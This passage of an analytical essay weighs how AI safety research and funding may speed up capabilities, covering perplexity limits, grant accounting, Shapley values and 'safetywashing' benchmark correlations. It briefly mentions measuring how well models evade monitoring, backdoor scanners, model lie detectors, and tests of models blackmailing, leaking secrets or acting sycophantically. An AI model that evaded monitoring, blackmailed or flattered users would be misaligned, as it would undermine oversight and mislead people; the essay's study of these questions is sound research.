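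Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in a limit based on pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity (summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究*, 2026). Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns later from reinforcement learning. Companies can also change it by adjusting how they train or test a model. And a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous.

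These are some of the figures that oaoage reports, with scores on Anthropic's capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their scores differ by 15.5 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but not the highest score. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses, but their scores rise from 130 to 140. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also finds that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress came from training after pretraining.

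In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much a limit would slow progress. He fits an equation to 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, predicting a model's score on Epoch's index from its perplexity and release date. Scores rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed perplexity, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a 95% range of 35 to 75%, so he concludes that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

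His 52% is an attributional figure, because it divides past progress between pretraining and everything else. The effect of a limit depends on what companies would do with the researchers and chips they could no longer use to lower perplexity. If companies moved them to reinforcement learning and raised the 6.9 points to 10, progress would continue at three quarters of its old speed. This example illustrates Kaplan's argument with numbers, and Ivanov doubts that his result would carry over to such a world. Progress could also be slower than his figure implies, if reinforcement learning gives diminishing gains on a base model that companies aren't allowed to improve.

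A limit also reverses the usual incentive to cheat, because a company would want a bad score to stay under the limit rather than a good one to impress investors. A bad score is also easier to get on purpose. Ivanov's example is a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, but it could be as capable as any other model.

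Kaplan is right that perplexity won't work as the only limit. oaoage reports that Anthropic wants to combine measures of general capability, of how well models can evade monitoring, and of how much AI speeds up AI research. Three limits would be harder for companies to avoid than one. A limit on perplexity could still be one of them, since a company that has to shift all its effort to reinforcement learning probably loses some speed.

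### Data that would identify the effect

One way to test whether METR's graph sped up AI is to compare progress before and after its publication in March 2025, but the result depends on which lab's progress one measures. nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on AI, points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the acceleration in 2024 was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models began improving about twice as fast only in late 2025. An analyst who looked only at Anthropic might therefore conclude that the graph sped up progress, but OpenAI's acceleration came too early for the graph to have caused it. nostalgebraist suspects that each lab sped up when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that Anthropic began later.

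The choice of measure causes the same trouble. Progress on Epoch's index sped up 11 months before METR published the graph, but *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that OpenAI's loss began falling about seven times faster in February 2026, 11 months after it. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a mundane explanation, that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from all the accumulated research at once. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use long outputs, which could explain why loss broke its trend when capability indices didn't.

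Records of training choices would be more useful. Labs buy practice tasks from outside companies, so their orders would show whether they asked for more tasks like METR's after March 2025. An analyst could also compare models' gains on tasks whose topics METR had published with gains on equally hard tasks it had kept private. Faster gains on the published topics would suggest that labs were training models specifically to do well on METR's tasks. The analyst would also need tasks unlike any of METR's to find out whether this training made the models more capable in general.

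Investment totals are too noisy to show whether the graph affected spending. Suppose that growth in AI spending varies by about 10 percentage points from quarter to quarter, and the graph raised it by 2 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, an analyst would need roughly 400 quarters of data from before the graph and 400 from after it, which is a century of data on each side. Investment firms' internal memos would be more informative, especially if they showed a firm changing its plans after a surprising METR result.

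METR could also run an experiment in which it randomly chose whether to publish each new result immediately or three months later, and then compared what investors and rival labs did in the meantime. This would work only for results that nobody else could easily reproduce, and it would detect only large effects. Delaying results would also delay any warnings that governments might have acted on.

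## Checking impact claims in safety funding and field-building

Grants pay for a large part of AI safety research, and funders have to judge what their money achieved. A funder might report that its grant trained 20 new safety researchers. That can be true in the sense that the grant paid for their training, even if all 20 would have become safety researchers anyway.

Four questions help to check such a claim:

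1. What would the grantee have done without the money? It might have closed, run a smaller programme or started six months later.
2. Would another funder have paid, and what would that funder's money otherwise have bought?
3. Who else claims the same result?
4. What else did the grant cause, including any speed-up in capabilities?

### Two funders and one programme

Suppose an organisation spends $1 million on a programme that turns 20 people into safety researchers. Funder A pays $600,000 and funder B pays $400,000. Each funder reports 20 new researchers, so their reports add up to 40.

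Attributional accounting that divides credit by money assigns 12 researchers to A and 8 to B. The effect of withdrawing either grant depends on what everyone else would do.

| What happens if one funder withdraws | Researchers lost without A | Researchers lost without B |
|---|---|---|
| The programme can't run on a smaller budget and closes | 20 | 20 |
| The programme shrinks in proportion | 12 | 8 |
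| The other funder fills the gap with money meant for a second programme that is half as cost-effective | 6 | 4 |
| The other funder fills the gap with money it would have left in the bank | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, both funders are right that the programme needed them, and the only mistake is adding their claims together. The third row shows funder displacement, which donors call "funging".

The table leaves out what the withdrawing funder does with its own money. If A moved its $600,000 to the second programme, it would train six people there. In the third row, that would cancel the loss. In the fourth row, A's original grant leaves the field with six fewer researchers than it could have had, although A's report would still list 20.

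Lists of grants can double-count money too. Open Philanthropy (2017) and Good Ventures, a foundation it advises, each have a web page for the same $30 million grant to OpenAI. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 overview of donors, warns that some money may appear twice in its table, for example when one funder supports another grantmaker.

### The giver's dilemma

When funders' plans depend on each other, it is hard to find out whether another funder would have paid. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver's dilemma”* (2014) describes two donors who would each willingly fill a charity's entire funding gap. Each would rather have the other pay and save their own money for something else, so both have a reason to hide their plans.

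GiveWell, which recommends charities, had just faced a real case in which a donor told it privately of a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million, while the donor would have supported a total of up to $8.3 million. If GiveWell had counted the gift towards its own target, it would have steered $1 million less to SCI from other donors, and SCI would still have ended up with $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet until everyone else had given, SCI would have raised $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target halfway between these two totals, at $6.8 million, and the donor agreed.

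The same cheque could therefore have raised SCI's income by nothing, by $500,000 or by $1 million. One reader proposed weighting the two sides by the money they controlled, which would have put the increase at about $220,000. A donor may have to negotiate its baseline with other donors, unlike a household joining a heating network, which doesn't have to negotiate with the power station. An auditor should find out what the funders knew about each other's plans when they decided.

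GiveWell also had Good Ventures announce its grants before the December giving season. If Good Ventures had waited and topped up every charity to its target, smaller donors' choices between those charities would have made no difference.

In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Hoffman objected to splitting gaps this way because he thought it treated other donors as opponents before they had done anything to deserve it. A commenter on GiveWell's post suggested that Alice and Bob should pool what they know, let one of them fill the gap, and send the rest of the money to the next-best charity. That would do more good than haggling over shares, but only if they want roughly the same things.

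### The argument over Shapley values

Nuño Sempere's *Shapley values* makes the same case for donors as for the twenty people choosing between a joint project and separate ones. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P needs both donations and produces 15 units of good, while projects Q and R need one donation each and produce 10 units apiece. Each donor can claim all 15 units from P, but Q and R together produce 20. The Shapley value credits each donor with 7.5 units for P and 10 for Q or R, so it favours Q and R.

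The philosopher Toby Ord objected that this works only while both decisions are open. If Bob has already paid for his half of P, Alice can complete it and produce 15 units, or give to Q and produce 10 while Bob's money goes to waste. Under a simple use of the Shapley value, she would choose Q. Sempere replied that donors who always treat other people's commitments as fixed are easy to exploit, since anyone can commit early to a pet project and wait for them to complete it. That risk is real, but a consequential account can include it by counting how Alice's choice affects her reputation with future donors.

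Another critic imagined a choice between two $5,000 donations. The first would help save three lives, but another donor is 99.9% certain to pay if you don't. The second would save one life that nobody else would save. A simple Shapley calculation gives you credit for 1.5 lives for the first donation and 1 for the second, but the expected number of additional lives saved by your donating is 0.003 for the first and 1 for the second.

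The training programme has the same problem. Under attributional accounting, each of its two funders gets credit for ten researchers, whether losing one grant would have closed the programme or the other funder would have covered the full cost.

*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* originally called the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for situations involving cooperation. A critic pointed out that everyone's Shapley values sum to the total good done, so a group trying to maximise the total doesn't need them, while a person who maximises only their own share will sometimes choose badly. The author agreed that Shapley values were the wrong tool and edited the post, but objected that telling people to "model counterfactuals better" doesn't explain how to cooperate. That objection is fair, because people who want to cooperate need to talk to each other before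 any of them calculates anything.

Shapley values can still help to divide a prize, or to stop a set of annual reports from together claiming more impact than occurred, but funders have to use them consistently. Sempere notes that if saving a life takes four indispensable parties, each spending $5,000, the counterfactual cost per life is $5,000 for each party and the Shapley cost is $20,000. A funder that switched from counterfactual to Shapley values would look a quarter as effective.

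### Results that come in steps

The second row of the training table is based on the assumption that 10% less money means 10% fewer researchers. Côté and Steuwer (2022) argue in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* that charity evaluators make this kind of assumption too often. Evaluators divide past benefits by past costs, or look at the latest change in each, and expect the next dollar to do about as well. This works for bed nets but not for campaigns against harmful customs, which may achieve almost nothing until enough people abandon the custom and everyone else quickly follows. Footbinding in China, for example, lasted a thousand years and then ended within a generation.

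A campaign for an AI safety law could work the same way. Suppose the law will pass once total spending reaches a certain whole number of millions of dollars, with each number from one to ten equally likely, and funders have spent $6 million without success. The past return is zero, but the next million has a one in four chance of passing the law. If the law had passed at $6 million, the past return would look excellent, but the seventh million would achieve nothing.

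Côté and Steuwer say that the Shapley value could in principle handle such cases, but only if the funder knew where the tipping point was. They would probably also object to the even odds in this example, since nobody knows the odds for a real campaign. They conclude that the best methods for comparing charities distinguish between them much less finely than evaluators would like. An auditor can at least avoid treating a failed campaign as proof that the money was wasted, or a successful one as proof that the next grant will work.

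### Counting the people a programme brought in

Field-building means bringing people into AI safety through courses, fellowships, student groups and events. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025) gave over $150 million through its field-building team in 2025. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Asya Bergal, a member of that team, reports a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Respondents named the four biggest influences on their careers, and 60% included a programme or organisation that the team funded, with 25% naming a university group and 20% the careers adviser 80,000 Hours.

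Bergal warns that some respondents came through field-building organisations and that the funder's name on the survey may have prompted them. A bigger problem with using the result as evidence of impact is that a person may not have needed something that influenced them. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites the survey after saying that the field wouldn't have grown nearly as much without such work. That may well be right, but the survey left out people who attended the same events and went into other fields, such as banking, and it couldn't show what the respondents would otherwise have done.

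The testimonials in Bergal's post are more informative because some of them include a replacement delay. One grantmaker guesses that friends at Oxford made her take AI safety seriously about six months sooner. Another says he would probably have found his way into AI governance anyway, but that a grant and a fellowship got him there much faster. Marius Hobbhahn, by contrast, says that Apollo Research, the evaluation organisation he founded, "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", a research training programme. He also credits a personal grant, a mentor's encouragement and start-up money from safety funders. If all of these contributors, including MATS, were indispensable, each could truthfully list Apollo as a result.

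Another problem with counting graduates' jobs is that someone else might have filled them. In an example from *Shapley values*, three equally good applicants with nothing else to do compete for one post, so it makes no difference to the work which one is hired. A programme that trained the winner has added to the work only if the post would otherwise have stayed empty or the winner is better than the runner-up.

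A better test would compare people a programme narrowly accepted with people it narrowly rejected, and check how many in each group work on safety a few years later. It would still overstate the effect if the graduates took jobs that the rejected applicants would otherwise have got.

In the discussion under Bergal's post, someone who appears to work at MATS said that its alumni hold eight safety jobs for every capabilities job, and guessed that even one safety researcher per hundred capabilities researchers might be enough to break even. But the eight safety researchers can speed up capabilities too. If safety work is 30% as useful for capabilities as direct work, as in the crowding model, they contribute as much to capabilities as 2.4 capabilities researchers, so counting only the capabilities jobs would miss most of the speed-up.

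### Did the safety community create the labs?

A larger charge is that people worried about AI risk helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. One critic says OpenAI and Anthropic account for a huge proportion of the past decade's progress. On this view, any estimate of safety research's side effects will be far too low if it leaves out the founding of these companies.

The possible effect is large. A participant in *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, a forum discussion, guessed that people with such motives who worked at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. That is 6 to 36 times the effect the crowding model gives for a decade of work by 100 safety researchers. A critic of Anthropic's founders offers some support, noting that Google's leaders refused to pool their computing for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. But many people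 at OpenAI had no connection with safety, and the participant thought others would give a lower estimate.

Others reply that this effect is in the past. When few researchers took human-level AI seriously, the safety community made up a large share of those who did, so persuading one more person could lead to a new lab. The idea is now widespread. The critics answer that most researchers who talk about it are following fashion, and that people who think for themselves about where AI is going still supply the plans that others carry out. They cite Anthropic, which they say took self-improving AI more seriously than its rivals and caught up with them from far behind.

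Both sides could be right about different decisions. A researcher who publishes a paper in 2026 can't change whether OpenAI exists, so its founding belongs in the baseline for that decision, but an account of whether the safety movement should ever have existed has to include it. A new training programme falls in between. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a lab that brings capabilities forward by six months, the expected speed-up is more than four hours, though nobody has good evidence for that probability.

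A commenter on Bergal's post argued that anyone who counts the harms of field-building so broadly that "all the labs are downstream" of it must count its benefits just as broadly. Those benefits would include a community that has a long record of taking the risks seriously and that people now turn to for advice. The commenter still found it plausible that the net effect was negative.

A symmetry rule requires an account to use the same baseline, cut-off and period for a decision's benefits as for its harms. The benefits and harms don't have to come out equal. The rule also doesn't set how far to trace either of them, so two people can follow it and still disagree.

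### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 is a good test because the funder explained its reasons at the time. It expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership in which its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. In its write-up, Open Philanthropy said that OpenAI had significant other funding and that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art, but it didn't discuss whether the grant might speed up that work.

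In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, another forum discussion, someone who had reread messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky put the chance that OpenAI wouldn't have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". Without it, OpenAI would probably have sought its next investment earlier, or its other funders would have given more.

A critic compared research at OpenAI to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. If OpenAI had no other money, $30 million would buy a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough. If it already had $100 million, the extra $30 million would raise its chance from 63% to 73%. If it had the $1 billion that its founders had said they might give, a breakthrough would be almost certain with or without the extra $30 million. The insider rejected the comparison, arguing that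 a lab can use smaller successes to raise smaller sums.

By money, the grant was about 3% of what the funders had offered altogether, so an attributional account might assign it 3% of whatever OpenAI went on to do, good and bad. The consequential accounts look like this:

| Scope | Possible harms | Possible benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: the money and the board seat | Slightly faster research between 2017 and 2019 | More attention to safety and governance while Karnofsky was on the board |
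| Broad: everything that followed | Staff who joined because the grant seemed to endorse OpenAI, and their part in ChatGPT and the race after it | Safety research by the same staff, and OpenAI's later promises to spend more on alignment |

Some participants took benefits from one row and harms from another. When OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of its computing power to alignment, one defender concluded that the grant had been worthwhile. That conclusion counts benefits from the broad row, so the defender would have to count the harms from that row too. (Another participant pointed out that the promise was based on OpenAI's computing power in 2023. If that grew 4.2-fold a year, as training runs had been growing, the promised amount would be below 0.1% of the total by 2027.) A critic makes the opposite mistake by blaming the grant for ChatGPT but crediting it only with Karnofsky's meetings.

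The defenders have one legitimate reason to expect more benefit than harm. Other donors could easily have replaced the money, but they might not have put someone worried about AI risk on the board. If so, a narrow account shows almost no speed-up and some gain in safety without breaking the rule. But the evidence of what Karnofsky changed is weak. The insider says that he encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety, and that influence on a board is hard to establish. Open Philanthropy had rightly planned to ask at each review whether the partnership had made a concrete difference at OpenAI.

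A broad account depends on how many people joined OpenAI because of the grant. The participant who guessed six months to three years thought the staff mattered much more than the money, but didn't think most of them were there because of the grant. If the grant was responsible for 1% of their effect, it brought AI forward by between 2 and 11 days. Under the symmetry rule, the grant also gets credit for 1% of the good those people did.

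Karnofsky later told an interviewer that he didn't accept that OpenAI had been a negative force, though he called the question highly debatable. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but thought OpenAI was probably more interested in the risks than the company that would have existed in its place. That comparison is right for judging OpenAI's existence, but not for judging the grant if OpenAI would have existed without it.

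### How safety funders describe their impact now

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists "wins" from ten years of grants. Most name a person or group "we've supported" who then did something useful. This is the first step of an attributional account. Readers learn that the funder paid for Cybench, a test of models' hacking skills, but not whether someone else would have paid for it.

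The same article does make some consequential claims. One is that outside donors can usually find grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants, partly because Good Ventures won't fund certain groups. That is the right kind of comparison, although the article gives reasons for the figure but no calculation. Another is that some grantees limit how much they take from one source, so $1 from a new donor can let Good Ventures give about $1 more. The new donor shouldn't claim the full $2, though. If Good Ventures would otherwise have spent its dollar on something half as good, the new donor's effect is $1.50.

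Recruiting posts make similar claims about people. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire the money would usually go unspent that year. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* attributes gaps in the field mainly to a shortage of promising applications. Both shortages can be real, but if a $30 million project needs a donor, a grantmaker and a founder, and each claims the full amount, they will report $90 million of impact in total. The unspent money may also fund work the following year, in which case the grantmaker would have prevented a delay rather than added $30 million of work.

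By autumn 2026, Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion to AI safety that year, compared with $351 million in 2025. Its post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls these sums a proxy for the opportunities the funder is finding and says impact takes priority over moving money. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. The largest grant, $160 million, went to a new alignment organisation led by the RLHF researcher Geoffrey Irving.

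Neither this post nor the 2025 article discusses whether the grants might speed up capabilities. Bergal's appendix on possible harms covers risks such as misrepresenting ideas or empowering the wrong people, but not a speed-up. A reply in the comments, apparently hers, argues that field-building adds little acceleration because so much other money and interest now flows into AI. Other funders differ in their aims. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Schmidt Sciences funds both safety research and work intended to accelerate capabilities, while Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants speed limits on AI.

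In the public record of each large grant, Coefficient Giving could state what it thinks would have happened without the grant and how many days it expects the grant to speed up capabilities. These estimates would often be wrong, but if the funder published them before the results came in, an auditor could check whether it had predicted harms as carefully as benefits.

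## Weighing faster capabilities against the safety gained

A safety team that expects its training method to bring capabilities forward by a week still has to decide whether to publish it. The team needs an estimate of how much safer the method would make AI and a rule for weighing that gain against the faster capabilities.

### Three rules, one list of projects

The simplest rule is to avoid any work that speeds up capabilities. Another is to choose the projects with the highest ratio of safety progress to capability progress. Paul Christiano, in the forum debate that produced the under-1% estimate, preferred to subtract a price for each day of speed-up:

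value = cut in risk − price per day × days of speed-up

The table applies the rules to three invented projects, each of which would take one team a year. Risk is the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, in percentage points. The last two columns give the value under Christiano's rule if a year of speed-up raises risk by 1 or 5 points.

| Project | Cut in risk | Speed-up (days) | Cut per day | Value at 1 point a year | Value at 5 points a year |
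|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner for hidden backdoors | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Lie detector for models | 0.030 | 0.5 | 0.060 | 0.029 | 0.023 |
| Training method | 0.100 | 7 | 0.014 | 0.081 | 0.004 |

Someone who wants to avoid speed-ups would choose the scanner or, strictly speaking, none of the three. The lie detector has the best ratio of safety gained to speed-up. The training method has the worst ratio and the largest speed-up, but at 1 point a year it is worth nearly three times as much as the lie detector. At 5 points a year it is barely worth doing.

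The ratio doesn't work for projects with no speed-up, because dividing by zero ranks even a trivial paper first. In Christiano's example, 10 units of safety with 1 unit of capabilities is better than 1 unit of safety with none, if both take similar labour. Ratios make sense when the total speed-up is fixed in advance. If a field were allowed only seven days of speed-up, and could repeat the lie detector project 14 times with equal success, it would cut the risk by 0.42 points instead of 0.1. But a team usually runs out of researchers before it reaches such a limit.

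Christiano's opponent, apparently Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, accepted that the underlying goal was a better ratio of safety to capabilities, but he didn't trust people to pursue it directly. Researchers face strong commercial pressure to make models more capable, and they can talk themselves into believing that the safety benefit justifies doing so. He therefore wanted a norm of measurably avoiding gains in general capabilities, especially as the field grew.

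That worry is reasonable. If the team has underestimated its speed-up by half, the training method's true value at 5 points a year is about −0.09. But a team that knows its estimates are biased can double its estimated speed-up before subtracting, and a project with a very large safety benefit could still have a positive value. Christiano thought that strict avoidance would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays. In a related discussion, another researcher compared strict avoidance to making renewable-energy researchers prove that their work emits no carbon.

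Christiano and Hendrycks also meant different things by capabilities. Christiano pointed out that a model that confidently states falsehoods is hard to sell, so making models honest or reliable has commercial effects. Hendrycks counted only general abilities such as reasoning and planning. He warned that worrying about every indirect effect would count against even discussing the dangers of AI, since that might attract investors. General abilities are easier to measure, but a consequential account can't leave out investment just because it is hard to measure.

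### The break-even price

The training method cuts the risk by 0.1 points and advances dates by 7 days. Its break-even price is

0.1 ÷ (7/365) ≈ 5.2 points per year

So the project is worth doing unless a year's delay would cut the risk by more than about 5 percentage points. To reject the project, someone who puts the total risk at 20% would have to believe that one extra year removes over a quarter of it.

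Putting the risk at 4% doesn't necessarily justify approving the project. Even a year that removed all the risk would be worth only 4 points, but someone with this estimate should probably also expect less from the project. If it removes the same proportion of the risk, it cuts 0.02 points and breaks even at about 1 point a year, which is again a quarter of the total. The two people can therefore make the same decision even if they disagree widely about how dangerous AI is.

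The speed-up is uncertain too. The earlier estimate for a method like this had a median of 7 days, an 80% range of 2 to 27 days, and an average of 12 days. The break-even value is 18 points a year for a speed-up of 2 days and 1.4 for 27 days. Because the harm rises in proportion to the number of days, the average is the right figure to use, which lowers the break-even value to 3 points a year.

The weakest number is the 0.1. Two hundred projects that good would eliminate a 20% risk entirely, which makes it a bold claim for one method, and nobody knows how to measure it. The required benefit is easier to reach for the field as a whole. In the crowding model, 100 safety researchers bring forward a year's progress by about three days, which adds roughly 0.045 points of risk at 5 points per year of speed-up. They would offset that if together they cut the risk by a twentieth of a point each year.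 That helps explain why Christiano thought the comparison wasn't close, though a single result with an unusually large effect could change it.

*Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* argues that the bar should be much higher and the case for any speed-up must be overwhelming. Money and prestige encourage people to find arguments for advancing capabilities, and one group can act on such an argument without anyone else's agreement. The essay also claims that small early gains compound, giving the example of a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, which grows at 20% a year.

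A critic, apparently the DeepMind safety researcher Rohin Shah, asked for equations and disputed the compounding. Suppose total investment starts at $200 billion and also grows at 20% a year. The extra $2 billion puts it 1% ahead, or about 20 days. After ten years the extra has grown to over $12 billion, but the total has grown to more than $1,200 billion, so the lead is still 1%, or about 20 days. Another commenter asked whether the argument would hold if growth were faster than exponential. It wouldn't if the pace of progress depends only on how capable AI already is, because the discovery then makes all later progress arrive earlier by the same number of days. The lead can grow if the discovery also changes something besides AI's capabilities, such as investors' willingness to take risks.

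### Screening benchmarks for capabilities

Pragmatic AI Safety, an approach Hendrycks helped develop, uses measurement to try to put the avoidance rule into practice. One example plots image-recognition methods by their accuracy and by how well they detect anomalies, meaning images unlike those they were trained on. More accurate methods generally detect anomalies better, so a researcher can appear to make safety progress just by improving accuracy. Even perfect accuracy would bring anomaly detection only to about 88% on a scale where 50% is guessing. Under this approach, researchers should therefore favour methods that detect anomalies better than their accuracy predicts, and test how each method affects general capabilities instead of trusting their intuition.

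It also breaks broad goals into parts. Making a model truthful can mean making its beliefs more accurate, making its confidence match its accuracy (calibration), or making it report what it believes (honesty). Only the first is a general capability, so a safety researcher should work on the other two.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, applied this kind of test to safety benchmarks. They worked in three steps:

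1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering mathematics, medicine, common sense and so on.
2. They combined these into one capabilities score per model, giving more weight to the benchmarks that best separated the models. This single score captured about 71% of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by capabilities and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A figure of 100% means identical rankings, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other.

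They arranged every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant safer.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
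| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, two standard American school math tests correlate at about 82%, and the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capabilities. A company could raise its scores on those benchmarks by training a larger model and then advertise the result as safety progress, a practice they call safetywashing. They recommended that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capabilities.

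Small choices of metric can matter a great deal. Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly and always states 90% confidence, while another answers 60% correctly and always states 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate model gets a better Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, because the score mixes accuracy with calibration. In the chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at 20.1%.

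Nobody seems to have repeated the study exactly, but later work supports parts of it. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight benchmarks that gave unreliable or uninformative rankings. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others of the same label, though privacy and unsafe behaviour got worse as capabilities improved. By contrast, models that did well on tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on tests of not refusing harmless ones, as one would expect of models that are simply cautious.

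Other results depend heavily on which models and scores researchers choose. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared models' general knowledge with how well they avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. The correlation was −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 across 40. On R-Judge, which tests whether models can spot danger in records of AI agents' actions, knowledge correlated at 0.71 with accuracy averaged over dangerous and harmless records, but at 0.16 with accuracy on harmless records. The correlation for harmless records had been 0.85 when they had tested only nine models. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are towards dangerous behaviour, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general quality and safety.

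A low correlation isn't evidence of a good safety test either, since random scores would also pass the screen. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used Ren and colleagues' data to compare benchmarks that had passed, and found that many were only weakly related to each other, except for three jailbreak tests.

### What the correlations leave out

These studies compare finished models. Correlations between the models' scores don't show who contributed to past progress, which an attributional account would cover, or how many days one project brings capabilities forward, which a consequential account would estimate.

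A commenter on *Safetywashing* pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer, and companies may have trained them with better safety methods, so a safety score could rise with capabilities even if capabilities did nothing for safety. If companies start removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the strong negative correlation for biosecurity could disappear. Someone who appeared to be one of the paper's authors agreed that the correlations weren't causal and needed regular rechecking.

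Safety work can speed up capabilities even when it doesn't correlate with capability scores, as InstructGPT shows. It made things up less often than GPT-3 but scored lower on several standard capability tests, so RLHF might have passed a screen based on those tests as safety work with no capability gain, despite its effect on products and investment. Screening by correlation could also reject useful safety work. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models avoid common misconceptions, correlates with capabilities at 81%, but a method that made an existing model avoid misconceptions without improving it at anything else would still be useful safety work.

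The correlations are more useful for estimating the *safety* gained. If larger models will avoid common misconceptions anyway, a project that fixes the problem today only brings the fix forward by a model or two. Sycophancy got worse as the models in the study became more capable, so waiting for better models looks less likely to solve it. Ren and colleagues similarly advise researchers to work on problems that will persist as models grow.

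### Work that takes years in sequence

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects the common argument that research is good if it advances safety more than capabilities. He thinks people who make this argument add up researchers' time as if all years of work were interchangeable.

In his simplified example, making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe takes 1,000 person-years of work. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people join in. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Research that brings AGI two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 parallel person-years.

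He suggests that deep theoretical ideas, such as what it means for a system to have a goal, take a long time to develop. He argues that fields in mathematics and physics often build up around slightly wrong concepts, which a new generation later replaces. Studying the behaviour of existing models is easier to divide among many people, so progress on it does not justify losing years to faster capabilities.

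This can be restated as the risk added by a year of acceleration. If there is a 4% chance that AGI arrives in the one year when the slow work would only just have finished in time, then bringing every date forward by a year adds at most 4 points of risk. That is below the 5.2 points at which the training method breaks even. But Soares would also dispute the 0.1-point benefit, because in his example the parallel work is useless if the slow work never finishes.

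The example works against his conclusion if AGI is close. If AGI is five years away and the theory needs 25, the theory won't be ready in time, and losing a week makes no difference. The argument is strongest for people who think the slow work needs about as much time as is left before AGI.

Some steps in the sequence may also depend on better models. One researcher said that expecting the world to solve alignment without AI experiments was like asking medieval theologians to work out physics without experiments. Early work on AI debate is a small example, since it had to wait for better models. Time helps less if researchers spend it waiting for something to test. Even so, Christiano agreed with Soares that safety researchers shouldn't build larger models sooner just to study them, because they can study them when they arrive.

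AI may also shorten the sequence. If AI systems could do Soares's theoretical work ten times as fast, it would take two and a half years instead of 25. But they would have to be good at the kind of thinking he considers hardest to speed up, and people would have to trust their answers.

Soares doesn't oppose every project that might advance capabilities. He is more positive about theoretical research on agency, partly because he expects the people doing it not to publish anything that would help others build stronger models. He admits that such unusual research could shorten timelines a lot if it shortened them at all, because others would be less likely to have the same idea soon afterwards.

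### Teaching AI to do safety research

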